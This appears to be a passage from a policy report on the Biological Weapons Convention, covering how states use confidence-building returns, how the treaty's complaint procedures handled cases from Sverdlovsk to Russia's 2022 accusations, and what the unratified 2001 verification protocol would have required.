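Some states use complaints about omissions to pursue other disputes. In August 2025 Russia complained that countries that carry out military biological work abroad do not report it, and proposed a new form for doing so. Several of the Johns Hopkins interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific aid to poorer countries. One interviewee wanted the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, because someone might twist the answers into disinformation.

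### Who reads the returns

Few of the officials who prepare returns regularly read other states'. In the ISU's poll of about 60 such officials, 7% (roughly four people) said they looked at other states' returns regularly, 34% sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. The poll may have missed a government's most attentive readers, who may work in its intelligence services or defence ministry. Still, the officials polled know the forms better than almost anyone, and most of them make little use of other states' returns.

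Figures from the ISU's website are consistent with light use. By August 2025 the site had more than 440 registered users from 126 member states. The other 63 members, a third of the total, had no registered users who could open the restricted returns there. The site held more than 2,300 returns and had received about 34,000 page views since its relaunch in March 2024. That is fewer than 15 views per return over 17 months, and some of those must have been of the home page.

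Governments that read returns are selective, and even well-staffed ministries did not try to read them all. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees described reading returns from neighbours, countries with similar research and countries they already suspected. Others looked for possible scientific partners, or for governments that might need help with their laws. A few delegations said they had raised questions directly with another government, but this seems to be rare. Interviewees who wanted a regular way of asking such questions also feared that states would take them as accusations and stop filing.

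Language is another barrier. Two-thirds of the 437 returns filed between 2017 and 2021 were in English, and the rest were in Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, in descending order. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating every return by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the BWC's annual budget. The website's automatic translation is much cheaper, but it works only on returns that governments have made public because it depends on outside software.

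Governments made public only 35% of the returns received by August 2025. That share has changed little. It was between 35% and 40% from 2017 to 2021, and Shearer and colleagues counted 31 public returns out of 104 in 2023. Universities and campaign groups, the readers most likely to have time for the returns, cannot see the rest. Several interviewees found this odd in a system meant to promote openness, especially as some of the same governments publish similar or more sensitive facts in their Resolution 1540 reports. Some governments apparently either do not realise that their returns are restricted or restricted them years ago and never reconsidered.

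Shearer and colleagues describe a cycle. Officials see little value in the returns because many are missing or unreliable and nobody analyses them. They therefore put less effort into their own, which makes the returns even less useful to readers. More analysis might reverse this. In the poll, 77% of the contact points saw value in some kind of collective discussion of the returns, which suggests that many would read more of them if they had a reason to.

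### What a clean return proves

An example with invented numbers shows how far a reader should be reassured by finding nothing wrong with a return. Suppose 5% of states are secretly making biological weapons, and that 60% of honest states and 55% of cheating states file a clean return, meaning one that looks complete and contains nothing suspicious. The remaining states file nothing, or file something that raises questions.

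The two percentages are deliberately close because many honest states lack the staff to file, and a state that is cheating has good reasons to file. A missing return might attract attention, and nobody will check a false one.

In a hypothetical world of 4,000 states, 200 cheat and 3,800 are honest. If 110 of the cheats and 2,280 of the honest states file clean returns, cheats account for 110 of the 2,390 clean returns. A clean return should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a state is cheating only slightly, from 5% to 4.6%.

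A missing or questionable return is nearly as uninformative. Of the 1,610 states with such a return, 90 are cheating, so it raises the probability that a state is cheating to only 5.6%.

Better participation would not help by itself. If training and reminders raised both percentages to 90%, a clean return would leave suspicion at 5%, because honest states and cheats would be equally likely to send one. A clean return lowers suspicion only if honest states are more likely than cheats to send one, and that gap would widen if the forms asked for details that were hard to invent consistently. If only 20% of cheats could send a clean return while honest states stayed at 60%, suspicion would fall to 1.7%.

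A tenth clean return adds very little to the first, because officials often update the previous year's return instead of starting again, and a cheat who has written one plausible return can do the same. If each year were instead a fresh test with the same odds as the first, ten clean returns in a row would lower suspicion to about 2.2%.

Inspections, or comparisons with satellite photographs and scientific papers, could add a check on what states report. If the check exposes 30% of the false returns, it catches 33 of the 110 cheats and leaves 77 among the 2,357 returns that pass. The chance that any one of those states is cheating falls to 3.3%. If the check exposes 90%, only 11 cheats remain among 2,291 returns, and the chance falls to 0.5%. Coverage matters as much as skill, because inspectors who catch nine cheats out of ten but visit only a third of the states that file will expose 30%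 of false returns overall.

These figures assume that the check never flags an honest state. The American projects of 2001 show why it sometimes would, since an inspector who found the Nevada plant would have found a real omission. If the better check also flags 5% of the honest states that filed clean returns, it produces 213 suspects, of which 99 are cheats and 114 are honest. The weaker check produces 147 suspects, of which only 33 are cheats. In both cases, most of the suspected states have done nothing worse than file an incomplete form, and inspectors would need a second, closer look to tell them from the cheats.

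## How suspicions of cheating have been handled

A government that suspects another BWC member of making biological weapons has two formal options. It can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. In about fifty years, members have held two formal consultative meetings, in 1997 and 2022, and sent the Security Council one complaint, also in 2022. None of the three concerned the Soviet Union, which ran the largest illegal biological weapons programme known.

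### How the two procedures work

*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) explains that the negotiators took much of the wording of Article V from the 1971 treaty against putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, but left out its provisions on verification. Review Conferences added a procedure between 1980 and 1991. A government can put its questions privately, without telling other members. If the answers do not satisfy it, it can ask Britain, Russia or the United States, which handle the treaty's formal paperwork as its depositaries, to call a meeting of all members. The depositaries must hold a preparatory meeting within 30 days and the formal one within 60, according to *Treaties are like roses* (Zanders, The Trench, 2022).

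Nobody can formally block the meeting, but members decide by consensus, and the accuser and the accused both take part, so either can prevent a finding. Article V does not oblige the accused to let investigators in. In 1972, the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat called direct consultation "redundant" between friendly states and "inoperative" between states at war or otherwise unwilling to cooperate.

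A treaty member that complains under Article VI must give the Security Council all possible evidence, but it needs nobody's agreement and does not have to try Article V first. If the Council opens an investigation, every treaty member must cooperate. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto it on matters of substance. Any of these five can therefore block an investigation of itself or an ally. The negotiators drafted a companion resolution that would have committed the Council in advance to act on complaints, with no veto, but they dropped it. They never settled who would investigate, what access investigators would have, or how a complaint would return to the treaty members if the Council did nothing.

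The wording also allows a complaint only when a member "finds" that another is in breach, so the member has to reach a conclusion before it can ask for the investigation that might justify it.

The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but that does not help a government that only suspects another of making them.

### The Soviet Union

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. In March 1980, during the treaty's first Review Conference, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain the outbreak. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which was plausible because livestock in the region do catch anthrax and people can catch it from meat. The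 United States kept raising the subject but never asked for a formal consultative meeting or complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The British official who wrote to Matthew Meselson in 1969 had expected the pattern of an outbreak to show its cause. In Sverdlovsk it did, but only once outsiders could study it. Meselson, who had at first found the Soviet explanation of bad meat plausible, took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and the wind had blown that way on 2 April 1979. Bad meat is very unlikely to have caused deaths in a line downwind of a laboratory.

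The laboratory belonged to a much larger programme. From the early 1970s, around the time it signed the BWC, the Soviet government built a network of institutes and factories, many of them under Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had little idea of its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior officials, defected to the United States in 1992. According to The Trench, Alibek had visited American installations and realised that Moscow's claim of a secret American weapons programme was untrue. In his case, a visit did persuade an expert that the other side had stopped.

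The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 but admitted no offensive work in them. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and said the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia's first Form F, the report on past programmes, followed that year. It confirmed that offensive work had continued until March 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect, but gave too little detail about sites, agents and quantities to satisfy Britain and the United States.

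In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with non-military ones. British and American teams went to several former Biopreparat sites, and Russian teams went to plants in Britain and the United States. The three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. No Western team was able to inspect the compound at Sverdlovsk.

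By then Russian diplomats were backing away from what Yeltsin had said. Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol* that when American negotiators cited Sverdlovsk during the talks on a verification protocol, the Russian delegation disputed their statement and again blamed tainted meat. Ward is not a neutral witness, having later presented the American case against Russia's 2022 complaint, but the reversal is consistent with Russia's refusal to open its military sites.

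Intelligence analysts raised the first suspicions, defectors revealed the scale of the programme, and scientists established the cause of the outbreak after the government that had hidden it was gone. The treaty's procedures contributed almost nothing. Private consultation produced a false answer that the United States had no way to test.

### Iraq

Iraq was not a member of the BWC while it was making biological weapons, although people often cite it as the treaty's second great failure. It signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council called on it to do so. A state that has signed but not ratified should not defeat a treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the treaty's detailed obligations. Members therefore could not have used Article VI against Iraq before 1991, and Iraq was not among the states asked to file returns.

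In April 1991 the Security Council created a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM could go anywhere, take samples, question staff, fly over sites and demolish what it found. The Council kept economic sanctions in place to make Iraq cooperate. No government would give inspectors such powers in an ordinary treaty.

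Even so, UNSCOM needed more than four years to get a confession. In August 1991, Iraq told the first biological inspectors that it had done a little defensive research. It passed off its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. The inspectors made progress by tracing Iraq's purchases. They established that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Revill and colleagues cite a judgement that understanding global trade was critical to the biological side of UNSCOM's work, and add that inspectors used satellite images to determine the size and possible functions of buildings.

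On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The next month Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and declared about 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

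Proving that nothing remained was harder. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but inspectors could not confirm this because it had kept few usable records. The United States justified its 2003 invasion partly by claiming that Iraq still had such weapons, relying heavily on an Iraqi defector's invented account of mobile germ factories. American investigators later searched the country and found neither the factories nor the weapons. Defectors did much to expose both the Soviet and the Iraqi programmes, but governments need some way of checking what defectors say.

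### Cuba's complaint against the United States

On 18 December 1996 officials in the Cuban province of Matanzas noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny crop-eating insect. The Cuban government linked it to an American fumigation aircraft that had crossed the island, with permission, on 21 October, and asked the United States about a cloud seen behind the plane. The United States replied in February that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner flying below. Cuba did not believe this. It reported the matter to the UN Secretary-General, the UN's food agency and the UN Disarmament Commission, and on 30 June 1997 it asked Russia to call a meeting under Article V.

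The procedure worked as the Review Conferences had designed it. Some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects but agreed to listen, and the meeting opened on 25 August, within the 60-day limit. Cuba and the United States had limited time on the first day to make their cases. Cuba also asked for a mechanism to investigate but did not press the point when the United States opposed it. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, told reporters that the flight and the infestation were both real but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them.

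The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members thought matters remained unresolved, while others thought that holding the meeting had itself fulfilled the duty to consult. They compromised by inviting written comments. Twelve states sent them, and on 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He gave technical complexity and the passage of time among the reasons.

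The evidence consisted of a flight record, a report of smoke and an outbreak two months later. Zanders lists several obvious steps that nobody took. The United States could have asked for independent genetic tests to find out where the insects came from. Cuba could have challenged the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not spray insects or their eggs, or asked the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack. Both sides let the matter drop, and Zanders credits the meeting with managing the conflict even though it did not establish what had happened. That is a fair description, but the meeting probably managed the conflict only because Cuba was willing to stop pursuing the accusation.

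### Russia's complaints about Ukraine

Russia had long accused American-funded laboratories in former Soviet countries of weapons work. It pressed the accusation further after invading Ukraine in February 2022, presenting documents that it said its troops had captured there. Many of these documents had been public for years, including on the website of the American embassy in Kyiv. The United States had also described the laboratories' projects in its confidence-building returns and its reports on scientific cooperation.

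Russia took the accusations to the Security Council three times that spring before it sent the United States written questions on 13 June and gave it ten days to answer. American officials replied that the attached documents were virtually unreadable and asked for legible copies. On 29 June Russia requested a formal consultative meeting. The meeting, held in private, opened on 26 August and continued from 5 to 9 September.

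Lentzos analysed the written statements from the meeting in *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter in a SIPRI yearbook. Russia raised four main matters: an American patent that it thought had military uses, the choice of germs in Ukrainian laboratory collections, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and Pentagon funding for Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine and the United States answered with statements and technical briefings. Ninety states attended, and only Russia alleged that anyone had broken the treaty. Of the 87 states other than Russia, Ukraine and the United States, 42 rejected the accusations, eight thought Russia had raised questions that deserved an answer, 12 took no side and 25 published nothing.

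The result was lopsided but had no effect under the rules. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that members reached no consensus on the outcome and notes, in nearly the same words as the 1997 report, that the consultation had followed the agreed procedure. Russia kept raising new matters during the week, so Ukraine and the United States could never finish answering.

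On 24 October Russia made the first complaint ever made under Article VI. In its letter, Russia argued that the United States and Ukraine had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, to report by 30 November. Russia and the United States would both have judged their own dispute, while Ukraine would have had no seat. Mexico's ambassador said it was unrealistic to expect a report in 28 days.

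A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russian diplomats had dismissed earlier assurances of this kind because UN officials relied on Ukraine's own returns and could not verify them. The diplomats were right about the returns, but this was not evidence for their accusation. Voluntary visits had not persuaded Russia either. In 2018, Georgia let foreign experts visit a laboratory that Russia had made accusations about, but Russia declined its invitation because such visits have no formal status under the treaty.

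The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft, Britain, France and the United States opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained. The abstaining members gave different reasons, which the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises. Ireland and Albania found no credible evidence. Brazil thought the conditions for an investigation had not been met, and Norway objected that the accuser had written the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before setting a precedent. Lentzos counts 13 members as finding the evidence inadequate, which seems a little high because neither India nor the Emirates gave that reason.

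It is still unclear whether a veto can stop an Article VI investigation. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed for lack of votes and did not mention a veto. Zanders takes this as a sign that the Council treated the matter as procedural, in which case no veto would apply. That inference is weak, because the draft received two votes in favour and would have failed whether or not a permanent member objected. Lawyers for at least one permanent member thought the draft was a matter of substance.

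So the procedures did not settle the accusation, but they showed how little support it had. They also disrupted the Review Conference that began later that month. Russia blocked any mention of the two episodes in the final document, so members did not agree on a review of how the treaty was working. Russia or any other member could start the process again. Earlier that year, Revill and colleagues had proposed that members agree on detailed procedures for both articles, including ways to investigate a suspect facility.

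### Accusations outside the treaty's procedures

The United States usually makes its accusations in speeches and reports instead. In November 2001 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, accused several governments of violating the BWC. A journalist repeatedly asked him whether Washington would use the treaty's procedures, as Cuba had, but Bolton did not answer. Pearson, Dando and Sims describe the exchange in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002). They thought a government that complained about cheating should first examine its own failure to use those procedures. That is reasonable, but an American official could reply that a formal meeting would have exposed intelligence sources and ended without a finding.

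The US State Department's April 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the BWC (US State Department, 2025). The department assesses that Russia has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department also raised concerns about North Korean and Iranian research and described continuing Chinese military work on toxins and other biological subjects with potential weapons uses, some of it using AI.

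These are one government's conclusions about four rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and badly wrong about Iraq in 2003, and an outsider could not have told from their public statements which claim was correct. Their findings are a reason to look more closely at the four countries, but the convention's members have no agreed way to do so.

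### Whether the ban worked anyway

No member has ever used these procedures to establish a breach, yet few governments seem to have built biological weapons. CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, and the way governments behave gives some support to that view. SIPRI likewise describes a strong norm against the weapons alongside weak institutions. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the Soviet Union went to great trouble to disguise its programme. Secrecy hinders a programme because it limits whom a government can recruit and how openly its army can train, and any scientist involved could expose the work.

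The rival explanation is that militaries have little interest in biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Few states would have programmes under either explanation, so we cannot tell which is right by counting programmes.

The count is unreliable. South Africa, another member, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, and there may be others that nobody has found. The known cheats are also a biased sample, since a government that wanted the weapons but gave up the idea because of the treaty would have left no programme to discover.

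Archives could provide better evidence. Minutes showing that a cabinet or general staff wanted biological weapons but rejected them because of the treaty would be strong evidence in the treaty's favour. Minutes showing that officials rejected the weapons as unreliable would suggest that demand was low. American records mostly fit the second description, but the United States is a poor test because it had nuclear weapons and helped to write the treaty. The most informative files would come from countries with capable scientists, hostile neighbours and no nuclear weapons, which were the countries British officials worried about in 1969. Most of those files are presumably still closed.

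A comparison with chemical weapons would also help, because no global treaty banned possessing them until 1997. If biological programmes became rarer relative to chemical ones after the BWC took effect in 1975, the treaty probably contributed, but if they had always been rarer, low demand is the simpler explanation. American diplomats pointed out during the treaty talks that the two kinds of weapon differed in military value, which suggests that at least part of the gap is older than the BWC. Comparing members with non-members is less useful, because a government that wants to keep the option of building biological weapons may decide not to join.

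The treaty's hardest test would be a rise in demand, which might come if new techniques made biological weapons easier to aim and control. The treaty would then have to restrain governments that had a real military reason to break it. So far, low demand probably explains more of the record than the treaty does, although members can no longer own the weapons openly without breaking a promise. The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a member that wanted them badly, and it expanded its programme after signing.

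## What the draft verification protocol would have done

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have let them check one another's compliance. Each state would have had to declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, and an international inspectorate could have visited them. The protocol never took effect, but its last draft shows in detail how much inspection a large middle group of governments was ready to accept.

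### From the experts' study to a draft

The Gulf War of 1991 drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons. At the Third Review Conference that year, BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint", leaving political questions for later.

In spring 1992 the experts listed 21 possible measures, then spent the next year and a half examining and comparing them, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (1993). In their final report, VEREX (1993), they divided the measures into off-site and on-site. Off site, governments could follow scientific publications, laws and trade in equipment, exchange declarations, and watch buildings from satellites or aircraft. On site, they could exchange visits, carry out inspections, or monitor a laboratory continuously with instruments or staff stationed there.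 The list also included interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations, according to slides by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). A medical examination might reveal that staff were immune to a microbe their laboratory claimed not to handle.

The experts found strengths and weaknesses in every measure. According to a chairman's paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference, they thought a combination of off-site and on-site measures could produce useful information. A satellite photograph may show a new building but not what is in it, and an inspector who finds one fermenter there cannot tell by looking that the owner bought four. Purchase records could provide that information, as they later did in Iraq. The experts concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty, but that some of the technology was still under development or hard to buy.

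At a special conference in Geneva in September 1994, members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. They gave it four subjects: definitions of terms, better confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and ways to implement Article X, on peaceful cooperation. Revill and colleagues, two of whom were diplomats at the talks, point out that verification was only one part of a package. Many developing countries cared at least as much about access to biotechnology.

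The mandate also set conditions that were hard to meet together. The compliance measures had to be reliable and cover all relevant facilities, but they also had to be cost-effective, be as unintrusive as possible and protect commercial and military secrets. The United States wanted a strong system at this stage. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that the United States proposed a mandatory regime with short-notice on-site measures, covering commercial, academic and government laboratories.

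The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which delegations put square brackets round any wording they disputed. The last version was still far from agreed, and Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets in it.

On 30 March 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward his own complete draft, the composite text. He kept most of the undisputed wording and chose a compromise wherever delegations disagreed. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that he intended it to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign of balance. By mid-May about 40 countries had supported it as a basis for further talks, while China, Iran, Pakistan and a few others preferred to keep working through the bracketed text.

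According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the composite text would have created an organisation in The Hague or Geneva with about 250 staff. By comparison, the ISU had three staff in 2022. The organisation's director-general and technical secretariat would have collected declarations and carried out visits. An executive council of 51 member states, elected to two-year terms, would have decided disputed cases.

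### Which sites states had to declare

Within 180 days of joining the protocol, a state would describe any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for that state. It would also describe its defensive work over the previous ten years. It would then file a declaration by 30 April each year. The subjects would build on those of the voluntary returns, but the annual declarations would cover more about production and about laboratories below the highest level of containment.

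Governments disagreed about how many sites to include. The richer countries, which have most of the laboratories, wanted to declare only the "most relevant" ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. Tóth combined several criteria in response. A state would declare every maximum-containment laboratory, but it would declare a high-containment laboratory, the next grade down, only if the working area exceeded 100 square metres and the staff had made vaccines, done certain other production work or genetically modified an organism or toxin on an agreed list. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, add that vaccine factories, laboratories for plant diseases and some work with listed agents would also have to be declared. To avoid narrowing Article I, the text used the list only to decide what to declare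 and made clear that unlisted agents could matter too.

Biodefence was the most sensitive subject. Every state would summarise its whole programme, including testing and evaluation. Tóth set a size threshold for declaring individual sites that studied toxins, how microbes cause disease, what makes them virulent or how they behave in air. A state would declare any such site that employed more than 15 people or used 15 person-years of work (a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year). A state with fewer than ten such sites would instead declare the largest ones, up to 80% of the total effort. Smaller sites with more than two staff, or more than two person-years of experimental work, would need only a brief entry and be exempt from follow-up visits.

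Under the draft criteria, the Munich institute in Germany's 2011 return would not have counted as a high-containment site, because its level 3 laboratories covered only 67 square metres. Its 65 staff were well over the biodefence threshold of 15, but they worked mainly on detecting microbes, so Germany might have argued that too little of their research was in the fields Tóth had named. The Pentagon's germ factory in Nevada is a harder case, because a temporary plant with a small crew could easily have stayed below the threshold.

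Declared biodefence sites would also report how much of the listed agents they held, in bands such as "up to 10 grams" or "10 to 50 grams". They would give both the total for the year and the largest amount present at any one time. A reader could then distinguish a laboratory that kept reference samples from one that had briefly grown a large batch, a difference the annual total alone might not show.

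The burden on most states would have been modest. Several governments surveyed their own sites during the talks and reported the results to the Ad Hoc Group. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Britain and the Netherlands also expected to declare tens of sites.

Unlike the voluntary returns, the declarations would have carried penalties for not filing. A state six months late with an annual declaration would have lost access to other states' declarations, and the executive council could have considered further measures. A state a year late would automatically have faced two more penalties. The available penalties included losing its vote in the annual conference of members and its right to sit on the council. Losing access would probably not have worried many governments, since few officials read other states' returns today,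 but losing a vote might have. However, a state that filed a false declaration on time would not have faced these penalties.

### Random visits

The secretariat could make at most 120 visits of all kinds a year. Of these, 60 to 90 would be "randomly-selected transparency visits" to declared sites, and another 6 to 30 would go to states that had asked for help with their declarations or with peaceful biology. Any visits to clear up doubts about a declaration would reduce these two allotments, but not below their minimums.

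A state's chance of selection would rise with the number of sites it declared, but no state would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. Every state with declared sites would receive at least two in five years. Some plants that made drugs and antibiotics would be exempt, at least until members had reviewed how the protocol was working.

Pearson and colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide. At 90 visits a year, inspectors would have reached 3.6% of them, or each site about once every 28 years on average. This rate was lower than the 8% planned in 2000 for one class of plant under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with its own inspectorate, but much higher than the 0.1% planned for ordinary chemical plants. The limits would also have spread the visits unevenly. Inspectors would have visited a country's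 only declared laboratory at least twice in five years, but in a country with 200 they could have visited at most 3.5% of them in a year.

Even a team that never missed anything would therefore have exposed only a few per cent of false declarations each year. The visits could still have deterred some cheating, because a government could not know in advance which site would be chosen, and Pearson and colleagues rely partly on this argument. But a government that wanted to cheat could have avoided these visits by using an undeclared site.

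The host would get 14 days' notice, including the name of the site. Up to four visitors could stay for up to two days. They could normally bring instant cameras, voice recorders, computers and protective clothing, but only the host could operate the cameras, and it could refuse the other equipment. The host would receive copies of everything the team collected. The text required the host to give the team enough access to do its job, but left "the nature and extent of all access" inside the site to the host's discretion. If the host refused access, the team could not mention the refusal in its final report.

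That last rule would have removed the most useful information a short visit might produce. Companies and armies have lawful secrets, so one locked room proves nothing, but a pattern of locked rooms across several visits would be worth knowing about. Some delegations complained about the rule for this reason. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway also wanted the visits to test whether declarations were accurate, but the composite text gave the visits the milder purpose of increasing confidence that declarations were "consistent" with activities at the site.

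### Following up an incomplete declaration

Suppose a state declared a vaccine factory but left out a production hall that another government could see in satellite photographs. That government or the director-general could ask for an explanation, and the state would have 30 days to reply in writing. If the reply did not settle the matter, the two sides would hold a consultative meeting. The state could end the argument at any point by inviting the inspectorate to visit the factory.

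If it did not, the director-general could "suggest" that it "might" offer a visit. If another 21 days passed without an invitation, the case would go to the executive council, where both the state that raised the question and the state under suspicion could take part in the decision. If the council could not reach consensus, it could impose a visit by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, or 34 votes if all 51 members voted. The host would then get seven days' notice.

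A state using all the time allowed could have delayed an imposed visit for at least 58 days, not counting the meetings. It could have removed a lot in two months, though probably not a production hall, and it would have had to make the building match the description in its written reply. Once the team arrived, the host would have had the same protections as during a random visit. The procedure would have worked best on honest mistakes, which a government could have corrected in its first letter.

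The rules were weaker for a site that a state had not declared. The director-general could ask the state to submit a declaration. If another government raised the matter, the suspected state could choose between the procedure that might end in an imposed visit and a separate consultation process. Negotiators called this choice the "fork in the road". A state might therefore have been safer leaving out a laboratory than describing it badly. The arrangement was a compromise between the European Union, which wanted compulsory visits to undeclared sites as well, and countries such as China and Iran, which wanted only consultation for them.

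### Starting an investigation

A government that suspected a breach of the BWC could ask for an investigation instead. Delegations had argued for years over how an investigation should begin. Many Western governments favoured a "red light" system, in which an investigation goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Many developing countries preferred a "green light" system, in which it goes ahead only if a majority votes in favour. The two rules would give different results when members abstained to stay out of a quarrel, which is common when a powerful state is involved.

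Tóth used both, depending on the charge and on where the investigators would go. The last column shows the votes needed if all 51 council members took part.

| Reason for the request | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
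| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs a majority in favour | 26 to start |
| Suspicion about a particular site | Needs a majority in favour | 26 to start |

The draft protocol would have made it easier for a state to invite investigators onto its own territory than to send them to another state's, and no state would have had a veto. Cuba's 1997 complaint was about an alleged attack on its own crops, so an investigation would almost certainly have gone ahead, and a team could have examined the insects while the evidence was fairly fresh. In 1980, the United States would have needed a majority to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak in the Soviet Union. Russia would also have needed a majority to send inspectors to Ukrainian laboratories in 2022, and it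 probably would have failed, because few states supported its accusations.

The voting rules would also have made it easier to start an investigation of a site than to impose a clarification visit, since an investigation needed a simple majority and a visit needed two thirds. But an investigation would have been politically harder to request, because the government asking for it had to allege a breach and supply evidence such as the approximate time and place. For outbreaks, it could not rely on press reports alone. If the council later decided that a government had abused the procedure, it could suspend that government's right to ask again.

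Investigations at a site would be much faster and larger than visits. The host might get only 12 hours' notice before a team of up to 25 people arrived in the country, and would have to let the team into the site within 108 hours of the notice. The team could stay for 84 hours. Field investigations of an outbreak or alleged attack could involve 30 people for 30 days. They could cover 1,000 square kilometres if the disease affected people and 7,500 if it affected animals or plants. Covering a larger area would require the host's consent.

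The host would have the final say over what the team saw. It could cover equipment, limit the time investigators spent in a room and, in a site investigation, refuse to let them take samples. In return, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. American officials objected that four and a half days was long enough to clean up a small laboratory. That objection applied less to field investigations, because the pattern of an outbreak is hard to hide, as at Sverdlovsk. If investigators found a breach, members could suspend the state's rights under the protocol or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the veto would again apply.

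### What trial visits showed

Governments tried out visits while negotiating the rules. The United Kingdom (1994) gave the special conference that set up the Ad Hoc Group a report on a programme of practice inspections. Pearson and colleagues list 11 later reports that delegations submitted between July 1996 and December 2000. The United Kingdom produced two alone and one with Brazil, and Australia produced two. Austria, Germany, Iran, Spain and Switzerland produced one each, and the five Nordic countries produced one together.

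Nine of the reports covered civilian sites, mostly factories that made vaccines, drugs or other biological products. The Spanish and second Australian reports, both from 2000, covered biodefence sites. Several trials had observers from other countries. Iran tested a visit at a vaccine and serum plant, although it opposed compulsory clarification visits to undeclared sites. The United States, Russia and China are not on the list.

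Companies worried most about trade secrets. Revill and colleagues write that the powerful American drug and biotechnology industries feared the protocol would lead to theft of commercial information. Biological samples are a particular worry because a company's most valuable property may be the strain of microbe it uses, and anyone with a few living cells can grow more. The recipe for a growth medium or photographs of a production line could also help a competitor.

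Pearson and colleagues conclude from the trials that visits under the composite text would pose "minimal risk" to commercial or military secrets. A sceptic might discount this finding, because they strongly supported the protocol and most of the governments that ran the trials also wanted visits. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, was less friendly to the protocol, but his testimony gives the finding some support. He told Congress in September 2000 that American companies and defence sites had so far lost no sensitive information through inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He was confident that the United States could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol took effect.

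The added work would also have been small. Pearson and colleagues estimate that industry in a country with many declared sites would receive about four random visits a year. The US Food and Drug Administration alone then carried out about 22,000 inspections a year, and its inspectors could demand far more than the protocol's four-person visiting teams, whose hosts would have controlled the cameras.

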